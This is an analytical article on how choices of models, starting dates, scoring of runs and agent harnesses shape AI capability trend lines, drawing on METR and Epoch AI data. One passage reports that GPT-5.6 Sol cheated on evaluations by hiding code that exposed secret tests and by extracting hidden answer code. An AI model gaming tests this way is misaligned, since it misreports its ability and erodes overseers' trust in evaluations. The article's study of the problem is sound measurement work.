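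Another problem is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model before the jump, so when the test leaves it out, there is no data for estimating the lower level. The post doesn't explain how the author handled this, and the choice affects how the step ranks against the other curves. On METR's horizons, predicting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the average of the other four models gives the step an error of 1.07, slightly worse than the constant's 1.03. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own horizon as the lower level reduces the step's error to 0.80, the lowest of the three curves, but defeats the purpose of leaving the model out.

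A step may still describe what happened well. Models can improve in jumps, and several readers of the post thought they do. But with only one model before the jump and four after it, there is too little data to tell a step from a line, or from a curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

### Objections from readers, and the author's reply in advance

Several readers objected to the mixture of five models, which comprises three Sonnets (Anthropic's mid-sized model), one Opus (its largest) and one model from OpenAI. The two flagships that METR tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, have horizons of 4 and 2 minutes, so testing only those two would have shown a fall instead of the clearer rise that one reader expected. The three Sonnets have horizons of 2, 6 and 8 minutes, and a line through them doubles every seven or eight months. Two points and three points are very weak evidence, but they show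 that the choice of tier can change the direction of the trend.

Other readers wanted to exclude GPT-5 because it is the only OpenAI model, so its score reflects how OpenAI's models differ from Anthropic's rather than how either company's models changed. This is a better argument than the complaint that GPT-5 pulls the trend down, because excluding a model for its low score is as arbitrary as placing a jump where the plot seems to have one.

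A further objection was that the merge rate hides partial progress. One serious fault is enough for a rejection, so a model can make fewer mistakes for some time before maintainers accept more of its code. METR's results partly support this. The reasons for rejection became milder between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of code that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable rose somewhat faster than the merge rate, by about 16 points per year instead of 12.5 before correction.

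The most common objection was that METR had not tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers regarded as a clear advance. The Decoder made a similar point about Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking when it reported on the study. These models came out after METR's series ended, so testing them would not show whether merge rates rose between February and September 2025. But it would be directly relevant to the claim that models had not improved for over a year, because that claim extends to March 2026.

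The author anticipates this in a postscript, accepting that there may have been another jump since Claude Sonnet 4.5 but pointing out that nobody had measured newer models' merge rates as carefully as METR had. The author also says that people had claimed rapid improvement throughout 2025 and had been wrong. The first point was fair, and it applies equally to a claim that the newer models brought no improvement. The second assumes the conclusion in dispute, because if METR's data can't show that merge rates stayed flat in 2025, they can't show that the people who reported improvement were wrong.

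### What the data could have detected

Finding no rise in the merge rate is informative only if the data would probably have shown a rise had there been one. A rough calculation shows how large a rise METR's sample could have detected.

The average raw merge rate was about 23%. On 95 issues, the standard error of one model's rate is √(0.23 × 0.77 / 95), or about 4.3 percentage points. Dividing by the golden baseline of 0.68 gives s = 6.3 points on the corrected scale. The standard error of the slope is then

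SE(b) = s / √Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

For all five models, the sum of squared distances is 1.00, so the standard error is 6.3 points per year. For the four models from February 2025 on, the sum is 0.20 and the standard error is 14.2 points per year. With a raw merge rate of 25%, the standard errors would be 6.5 and 14.6 points per year.

METR's corrected merge rate rose by about 18 points per year over the whole series. If the true slope was the same after February 2025, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the rise only about one time in four, because the slope's standard error is 14.2 points per year. The estimated slope would be zero or negative about one time in ten. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise over those seven months, the true slope would have to be about 40 points per year.

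An estimated slope of exactly zero since February 2025 would be only about twice as likely under no progress as under progress of 18 points per year. Failing to detect improvement is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The automated tests have the same problem. The pass rate rose by about 20 points per year over the same four models, and each model scored higher than the one before, but this rise is only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

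The calculation assumes that every model has about the same merge rate, that the golden baseline is exact, and that errors for different models are independent. The first assumption makes little difference. An error in the baseline would scale the slope up or down, but could not turn a flat trend into a rising one. Independence is less realistic because all the models attempted the same issues, and an issue that is hard for one is probably hard for the others. The resulting correlation makes comparisons between models more precise. If it were 0.3, for example, the standard error since February 2025 would fall from 14 to about 12 points per year, and a slope of exactly zero would favour no progress by about three to one instead of two to one.

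The calculation also assumes that models differ from the trend only through sampling error. This assumption has the opposite effect, making the standard error too small. GPT-5's weak code quality suggests that there are real differences between models released at about the same time. If these differences had a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the trend since February 2025 would rise from 14 to about 19 points per year.

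METR's published intervals do not show how much the slope might vary if METR had chosen five other models from the same period, because its resampling kept the same five models. Every resample included GPT-5 in August 2025 and had no model between June 2024 and February 2025.

An ordinary regression interval comes closer to describing that variation, because it estimates the scatter from how far the models lie from the line. For METR's five horizons, the 95% interval runs from halving every six months to doubling every three months. It still treats the models as random draws from a larger population, but METR picked them mainly from one company.

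## Which models and runs belong on a trend line?

The right models for a trend line depend on what the line is for. A customer who always buys the best agent wants to know how fast the top score rises, while a researcher may want to know how fast one company's models improve. METR's merge-rate series fits neither purpose well, because it consists of Anthropic's models plus a single OpenAI model near the end.

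### Plotting every model

A line through every tested model shows how the typical release improves, but it can mislead when the mix of releases changes. If developers start selling small, cheap models, the average score may fall that year even though every large model beats its predecessor. A company that releases ten variants also gets ten times the weight of a company that releases one.

A trend line can include only models that somebody chose to test. METR tells readers not to treat *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running collection of estimates, as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the collection had no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, overstates how selective METR is when it claims that METR adds a model only if it expects the model to push the frontier.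 METR has also measured several open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, and says it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity.

When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because it saw little point in rerunning models that had been far from the frontier at release. Of those 14, 11 had been state of the art when they came out, compared with 17 of the original 33, so a line through all the models in the new set is close to a line through only the state-of-the-art ones.

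### Plotting only the record-setters

According to Epoch AI, its own trend analyses and METR's have by default used only models that were state of the art at release, meaning they scored higher than every earlier model. A trend line through these models shows how fast the best available performance rises.

A trend line through only record-setting models can only go up, even if models aren't improving, because each record is higher than the last. If ten models have identical ability and their scores differ only by chance, the first sets a record automatically, the second has a 1/2 chance of beating it, the third has a 1/3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. The last record is the highest of the ten scores, which on average is 1.5 standard errors above the models' true ability. With a standard error of five points, as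 for a pass rate on 95 issues, the line would rise by about eight points without any progress.

If a chart includes only models that set a new record, their scores will tend to be too high. A model about as good as the current record-holder is included if its score comes out a little high and left out if it comes out a little low. Real progress reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If each release improves on the last by much more than the measurement error, nearly every model sets a record and luck hardly matters.

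Luck raises the slope only if it inflates later records more than earlier ones. This usually happens at the start of a series, because the first model sets a record whatever its score. Luck also inflates records more when more models are candidates for each record, or when the measurements become noisier.

METR's horizon estimates have become noisier for the most capable models. *How to game the METR plot* points to a shortage of tasks. The record horizons of 2025 fell between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

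However, these intervals overstate how much chance affects comparisons between models. In a reply to another critical post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher explained that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. All the models attempt the same tasks, so the differences between them are generally more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. A model can still set a record because its training happens to suit the few long tasks in the set.

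On the time horizons that METR derived from the maintainers' verdicts, a trend line through only the record-setting models, the three Sonnets, rises about twice as fast as one through all five models.

### Choosing models by one score and comparing them on another

METR (2026) chose its models largely for their test scores, which can bias a comparison between test scores and maintainers' verdicts. Models with record pass rates tend to have benefited from luck or from training that suits the tests, and only part of that advantage carries over to maintainers' verdicts on the code.

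A rough calculation suggests that the bias in the level gap, meaning the pass rate minus the merge rate, is small. Suppose luck adds five points to a model's pass rate. Maintainers accepted about 58% of the code that passed, a figure corrected for reviewers' inconsistency. If they accept the extra passing submissions at the same rate, the merge rate rises by about three points and the gap widens by about two. METR's average gap is 24.2 points.

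The slope gap is more vulnerable because it was only 9.6 points per year. If luck or contamination inflates newer models' test scores more than older models', the pass rate will rise faster than the merge rate even when code quality is improving steadily. Selection can also narrow the slope gap, as in METR's state-of-the-art-only variant, which left out GPT-5.

The decision to exclude GPT-5 was close. It passed the tests on one more issue than Claude Opus 4, so it would have counted as a record-setter if METR had looked only at these five models and these issues. Choosing models without using either score, for example by taking every mid-sized Anthropic model, would avoid the problem, but the result would then apply only to one company's mid-sized models.

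### Flagships and single developers

Plotting only numbered flagship releases shows how much each new generation improves on the last. A disappointing flagship stays on the chart, so the line can fall as well as rise. But companies choose the names, so they can give a modest update a new number or put a large improvement into a variant that this approach leaves out. For example, it would miss the gain on METR's older tasks from GPT-5, which had a horizon of 138 minutes, to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding variant released three months later that had a horizon of 173 minutes.

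Restricting a trend line to one developer removes differences between companies, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's apparently different standards of code quality. But the line then measures how fast that company improves, which may differ from the frontier's rate because a company that started late can improve quickly by catching up. Each line also has fewer data points.

### Matching models on price or effort

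Newer models often score higher partly because they do more work on each task. Comparing models at the same price or reasoning effort shows how much scores improve when the budget is fixed.

Prices and effort settings are poor measures of that budget, though. Companies set prices for commercial reasons, and a model with a low price per token can be expensive per task if it uses many tokens. "High" effort may mean very different amounts of reasoning at two companies, and many older models have no such setting. It would be better to record the cost or number of tokens each model actually used per task and match models on that.

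Matching also changes what the line shows about the frontier. A fixed low budget may exclude the strongest models or stop them before they finish. The matched line can also rise without any advance at the frontier, because cheap models can improve rapidly while the best available model does not.

### Epoch AI's four versions of the same data

In its study of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI tested how much some of these choices matter by preparing each of its four series of capability scores in four ways. One version contained only models that were state of the art at release. Another contained the numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying each record forward until a new model beat it and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

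Drawing straight lines between records corrects for changes in how often companies release models. Suppose the technology improves steadily, but companies release a model every six months at first and every two months later. If an analyst instead carries each record forward until the next one, the record is on average three months behind the technology in the first period and one month behind in the second. The more frequent releases would then look like two extra months of progress.

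Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions, including the speed-up on three of its four measures, held in all four versions. For those three, which include its general capabilities index, separate trend lines for reasoning models and all other models described the data best overall. Reasoning models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Scores jumped when these models arrived, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

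The exact growth rate was much less certain, because several other accelerating curves also predicted the data well. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML V2 was also the closest of Epoch AI's four measures to a fixed-budget comparison, so the result is consistent with part of the speed-up elsewhere coming from models doing more work. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

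The agreement between the four versions is also limited as evidence, because three of them contain the same record-setters. Any bias from lucky records would affect all three. The speed-up also appeared in the numbered releases, the only version with a different selection of models. This is the study's best evidence that the speed-up does not depend on the selection rule.

### Where the line starts

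An inclusion rule also sets a starting date. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods, all ending with the same recent models. The table includes results from METR's older set of tasks, and the last column converts the newer results into growth per year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
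| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

These differences greatly affect forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in METR's January table, had a horizon of 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours). A year of growth at the three newer rates would bring that to 19, 37 or 93 hours.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to weigh the trend since 2019 against a faster recent trend when she made her predictions for 2026. The longer trend implied a record time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real. About five weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative.

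One reading of the table is that progress accelerated. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The faster trend continued with o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later, so nobody chose 2024 as a starting date after the fact to make the line steep. Epoch AI's results also point to a cause, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

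The steepest figure may instead reflect the choice of window. Shorter windows contain fewer models, and METR gave no confidence interval for growth since 2024. If reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as faster growth, a straight line that starts just before the jump will be steeper than the growth that followed it. Moving the start by a few weeks can make a large difference. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months. Starting instead from o3 in April, with its horizon of 121 minutes, gives a doubling every 5.2 months, not far from the long-run average of 6.5 months. Each calculation uses only two models, so neither is a good estimate of the trend.

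The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Near the start of the period since 2023, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the newer tasks. Near the end, those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the line steeper, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. The trend since 2019 changed very little, but METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 rather than running those models on the newer tasks.

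The scale may also exaggerate growth in the early part of the recent windows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The windows from 2023 and 2024 begin with models whose horizons were only a few minutes, so part of their fast growth comes from this easier range. This can't explain the growth during 2025, when the best models' horizons were already above 30 minutes.

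Growth since 2024 was probably faster than before, but the 88.6-day doubling time is a poor estimate of how much faster. The doubling time since 2023 at least has an interval, 107 to 161 days, although METR calculated it by resampling tasks and runs, not by varying the models included. METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026. Its later doubling times, as given in a chart by Poleg with data up to April, were still shorter since 2023 (about 129 days) than overall (about 188 days).

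It is unclear whether growth sped up again in 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) argues that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is no higher than the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described models' abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

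The starting date of the merge-rate data matters mainly in comparisons with METR's other results. Themerge-rate series begins in June 2024, so its slow growth should be compared with growth in time horizons since 2024, not with the seven-month doubling time since 2019.

### Which runs count

After choosing the models, an analyst has to decide which of their runs to count. For its horizon measurements, METR normally runs each model six times on every task. It then looks for runs in which the model exploited a fault in the task or broke the task's rules, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

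For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision mattered more than anything else. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

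| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard rule is to count a run as a failure if the model cheated. This measures what the model achieved within the rules, but may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

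The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or roughly two and a half years of progress at the long-run rate. The treatment of runs also determines whether the model belongs on a trend line that includes only record-setters. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. With either of the other two estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol would set a record by a wide margin.

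METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which fits the lowest figure best. But it would be circular to choose an estimate because it fits the expected trend and then use it to test that trend. It is safer to decide in advance how to treat cheating and apply the same rule to every model, although some cheating may still go undetected. If newer models hide their cheating better, more of it will count as success and the trend line will be too steep.

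METR makes a similar choice by publishing a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. This keeps bad measurements off the chart, but the strongest models may be the most likely to be missing, because they are often the hardest to measure.

### What developers publish

Before outsiders test a model, its developer chooses which variants to release and which scores to announce. The best-documented case is from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4.

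The advantage arises in the same way as a lucky record. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. Real variants differ, so some of the winner's lead will be real, but outsiders can't tell how much without seeing the other scores. They also couldn't be sure that the variant on the leaderboard was the model customers got. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and submitted private variants to measure the advantage directly.

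Selection makes a trend too steep when companies test more variants for each successive release. If every company always tested the same number, selection would raise all scores by a similar amount and leave the slope unchanged. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private variants, such as three at a time. These rules would not cover benchmarks with public tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, because developers can run those on their own computers as often as they like.

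By late 2026, unreleased models also mattered to trends because some of them were stronger than anything on sale. A trend through public models can therefore lag behind what companies have already built. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

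In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models could attribute this result to a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. Thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Adding them raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

But adding unreleased models can make periods harder to compare. The Indian Express mentions three whose training ended between July and October 2026, and only one from earlier years, in 2022. If a trend line includes the company's newest internal models but relies almost entirely on public releases for the earlier period, it applies different inclusion rules to the two periods. The dating method also needs to be consistent, because dating a model by the end of its training places it earlier on a chart than dating it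 by its launch.

Outsiders can do little to check how much this matters. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

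## How much does the harness change a model's score?

A model's score also depends on the harness it runs in. In controlled comparisons from 2026, switching between popular coding harnesses usually changed a model's score by a few percentage points, often no more than repeating the run in the same harness did. But for some combinations of model and harness, the difference was 10 points or more, and on a benchmark of puzzle games, one model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

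### The parts of a harness

The 'action loop' is the central part of a harness. The simplest kind, ReAct, alternates between actions and their results, and Epoch AI's current harness works this way. METR's more elaborate Triframe adds several steps before each action. An adviser plans a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate the proposals, and only the top-rated action runs. This can catch a bad action before it runs, but each added step uses more tokens.

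The loop also affects how an agent fails. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses and found that each harness produced much the same pattern of failures with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns. OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, partly because it was the only one without a limit on turns.

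A model can do all its work through a command line, but many harnesses add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Brand and Denain describe the tools in SWE-agent, an older harness: a viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and a search tool. These worked better than ordinary shell commands for the models of the time. However, some models in Epoch AI's 2025 runs often failed to call such tools correctly and did not complete the task as a result. Strong recent models seem to depend less on special tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. Claude Opus 5 usually solved 35 or 36 of 45 hard issues, and its score stayed within one issue of that in both tests.

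A harness's prompts can give a model good working habits, or habits that suit a different setting. For example, Claude Code and Codex both tell the model to keep a to-do list for long tasks, which helps only if the model revises the list. Prompts also take up space in the model's context window. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code sent 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode sent 7,000, and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent sent 800.

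A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once, and the record of a long task can exceed that limit. Some harnesses then drop the oldest messages, while others replace them with a summary (compaction). Mini-SWE-agent does neither, so the run ends when the window is full. This happened in 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, although mostly on tasks that it also failed in the other harnesses.

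Good context management helps most when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with a window of 20,480 tokens. The better configuration raised the number of solved issues from 43 to 72. With a wide window, the two scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

Some harnesses let the main agent start sub-agents, for instance to search the code without filling up the main context. There is little evidence on what sub-agents alone contribute. In Vats and Golev's experiment, OpenHands-SDK, which uses them, succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts at writing new programs, compared with 6 of 16 for each of the other two harnesses. But OpenHands-SDK also has its own retries and checks, and 16 attempts is a very small sample.

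Finally, the harness or the benchmark limits tokens, turns and time, and the machine that runs the agent's code has limited memory. Reaching any of these limits can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most of its time horizons with the harnesses ReAct and Triframe. Some readers doubted the results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR therefore compared the two pairs of harnesses on its newer set of tasks. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

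Neither native harness produced a significantly longer time horizon. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Each bootstrap sample is a set of results the same size as the original data, drawn from it at random with repeats allowed, so the horizons vary slightly between samples. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if one harness has the longer horizon in more than 97.5% or less than 2.5% of samples.

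Claude Code did better in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what chance would produce. Codex did better in 14.5% and Triframe in the other 85.5%, which somewhat favors Triframe. If the bootstrap results roughly follow a normal curve, Triframe's lead was about one standard error. Neither percentage measures the size of the difference, and noisy data pull both towards 50%, so a native harness could still have a moderate advantage that this test failed to detect.

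A shortage of tokens was probably not what held Claude Code back. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in both harnesses, and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, counting unfinished runs as failures, and the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR then repeated the measurement of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with a budget of 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

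The transcripts suggest other reasons. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do something more, such as commit its changes, when there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, it several times used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the answers. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and can correct such mistakes, whereas its tasks allow no human input.

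METR also notes that its versions of the two harnesses were rough, with some timeouts, and that a prompt discouraging the model from giving up early might have helped moderately. It adds that GPT-5-Codex, a variant trained for coding, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does. METR doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon, though even a doubling would be large.

The test is also limited because it compared each native harness only with whichever of METR's two harnesses seemed to suit the model better. According to METR's preliminary measurements, that was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The test supports METR's published horizons for these models, and less formal tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement. But it doesn't show that any simple harness would do as well as a native one.

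### Fixed-model comparisons on coding benchmarks

To interpret a difference between two harnesses, we need to know how much scores vary when neither the model nor the harness changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of individual tasks on SWE-bench Verified. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run of the benchmark they used. Many harness comparisons use only one run for each pairing of model and harness, so they can't distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

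Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs to measure how much outcomes vary by chance. On the 45 hardest issues in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of issues in the median case. Repeating a run also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%.

Four of the models also attempted 445 easier issues. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within 0.2 points of each other, even though Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text with every step. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash results show why repeats matter. The three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant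 3.4 points. Over both runs together, the difference was not significant.

There were exceptions in both directions. On the 445 issues, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. On the 45 hardest issues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

Liu and Han suspect that the limit on the length of a single response explains the low score for Qwen3.8-27B. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han then ran 73 affected issues twice with the original limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase that is not quite statistically significant. The increase is also only six or seven issues per run, or about 1.5 points on the whole set, so the limit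 may explain only part of the low score.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on private tasks that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Each model ran in its native harness, which was its developer's software kit for agents, and in deepagents, a neutral harness. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its native harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, but the intervals for both differences include zero. With only 80 tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The tasks were also not a random sample, because Arjmandi included every task on which the two native agents had disagreed in a first round.

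Small comparisons by other groups also found modest differences. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research centre imec tested two open models in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Each combination of model and harness solved between 28 and 33 tasks. However, imec excluded the runs in which agents in Pi got stuck in endless loops, a problem that someone using Pi would have faced.

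Gaps are larger when the common harness is very plain. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compares models in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. As a check, it also ran three versions of GPT-5.4 in Codex on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that all three scored higher in Codex, by 4 points for the full model and by 12 and 15 points for the two smaller ones. For the older GPT-5, the gap was 25 points. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

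Older models show similar gaps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects three scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. It warns that such collections are not controlled experiments, because different groups ran the tests.

| Source | Tasks | Model | Score in each harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 391 from SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code 95.1%, OpenCode 93.4%, mini-SWE-agent 93.1% |
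| Liu and Han | 445 from SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.8-27B | mini-SWE-agent 79.3%, Claude Code 78.2%, OpenCode 70.1% |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 500, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's 63.7%, SWE-agent 63.2%, mini-SWE-agent 52.8% |
| CAIS | 731, SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | Codex 54.7%, Terminus-2 50.5% |
| CAIS | 731, SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | Codex 52.1%, Terminus-2 37.4% |
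| Vats and Golev | 50 from Terminal-Bench Pro | MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode 46%, OpenHands-SDK 46%, Goose 38% |
| Arjmandi | 80 private tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | deepagents 50.0%, Anthropic's 48.8% |

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so scores on the benchmark should be treated with some caution.

Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better score. Vats and Golev cite results from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as compiling programs and setting up software. The team measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring run used 65 times as many input tokens.

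### Do different harnesses solve different tasks?

A model may solve different tasks in two harnesses even when its scores are equal. Hardy and colleagues found evidence for this when they analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in several harnesses on nine benchmarks of coding, science, web use and customer service, and was introduced with 21,730 runs (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025). They found an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the harness than on the model.

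They estimate that model rankings differed most between harnesses on a web-browsing benchmark and least on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The leaderboard provides little evidence about coding harnesses in particular, because its version of SWE-bench Verified has 24 models but only 26 pairings of model and harness. At most two models ran in both harnesses.

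*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that choosing the best harness for each CORE-Bench task after the fact would bring both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to 100%. This result overstates what the harnesses contribute. Choosing the best of several repeat runs in a single harness would also raise the score, because agents sometimes succeed by luck.

Repeat runs are a fairer test of whether a harness suits certain tasks, because a real advantage should recur on the same tasks. Liu and Han looked at issues where, in each of two runs, one harness succeeded and the other failed. The same harness succeeded both times on five issues, and the successful harness changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce. This covers only 12 issues and two models, so it doesn't refute the finding of Hardy and colleagues, whose data also include harnesses built for one particular benchmark. But if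 only one harness solves certain tasks in a single run, that is weak evidence that it suits them.

### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games. It isn't a coding benchmark, but it shows how much the harness can change the score of even one of the strongest models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best scores in two harnesses, published on the same day in September 2026, were 62.7% and 99.9%.

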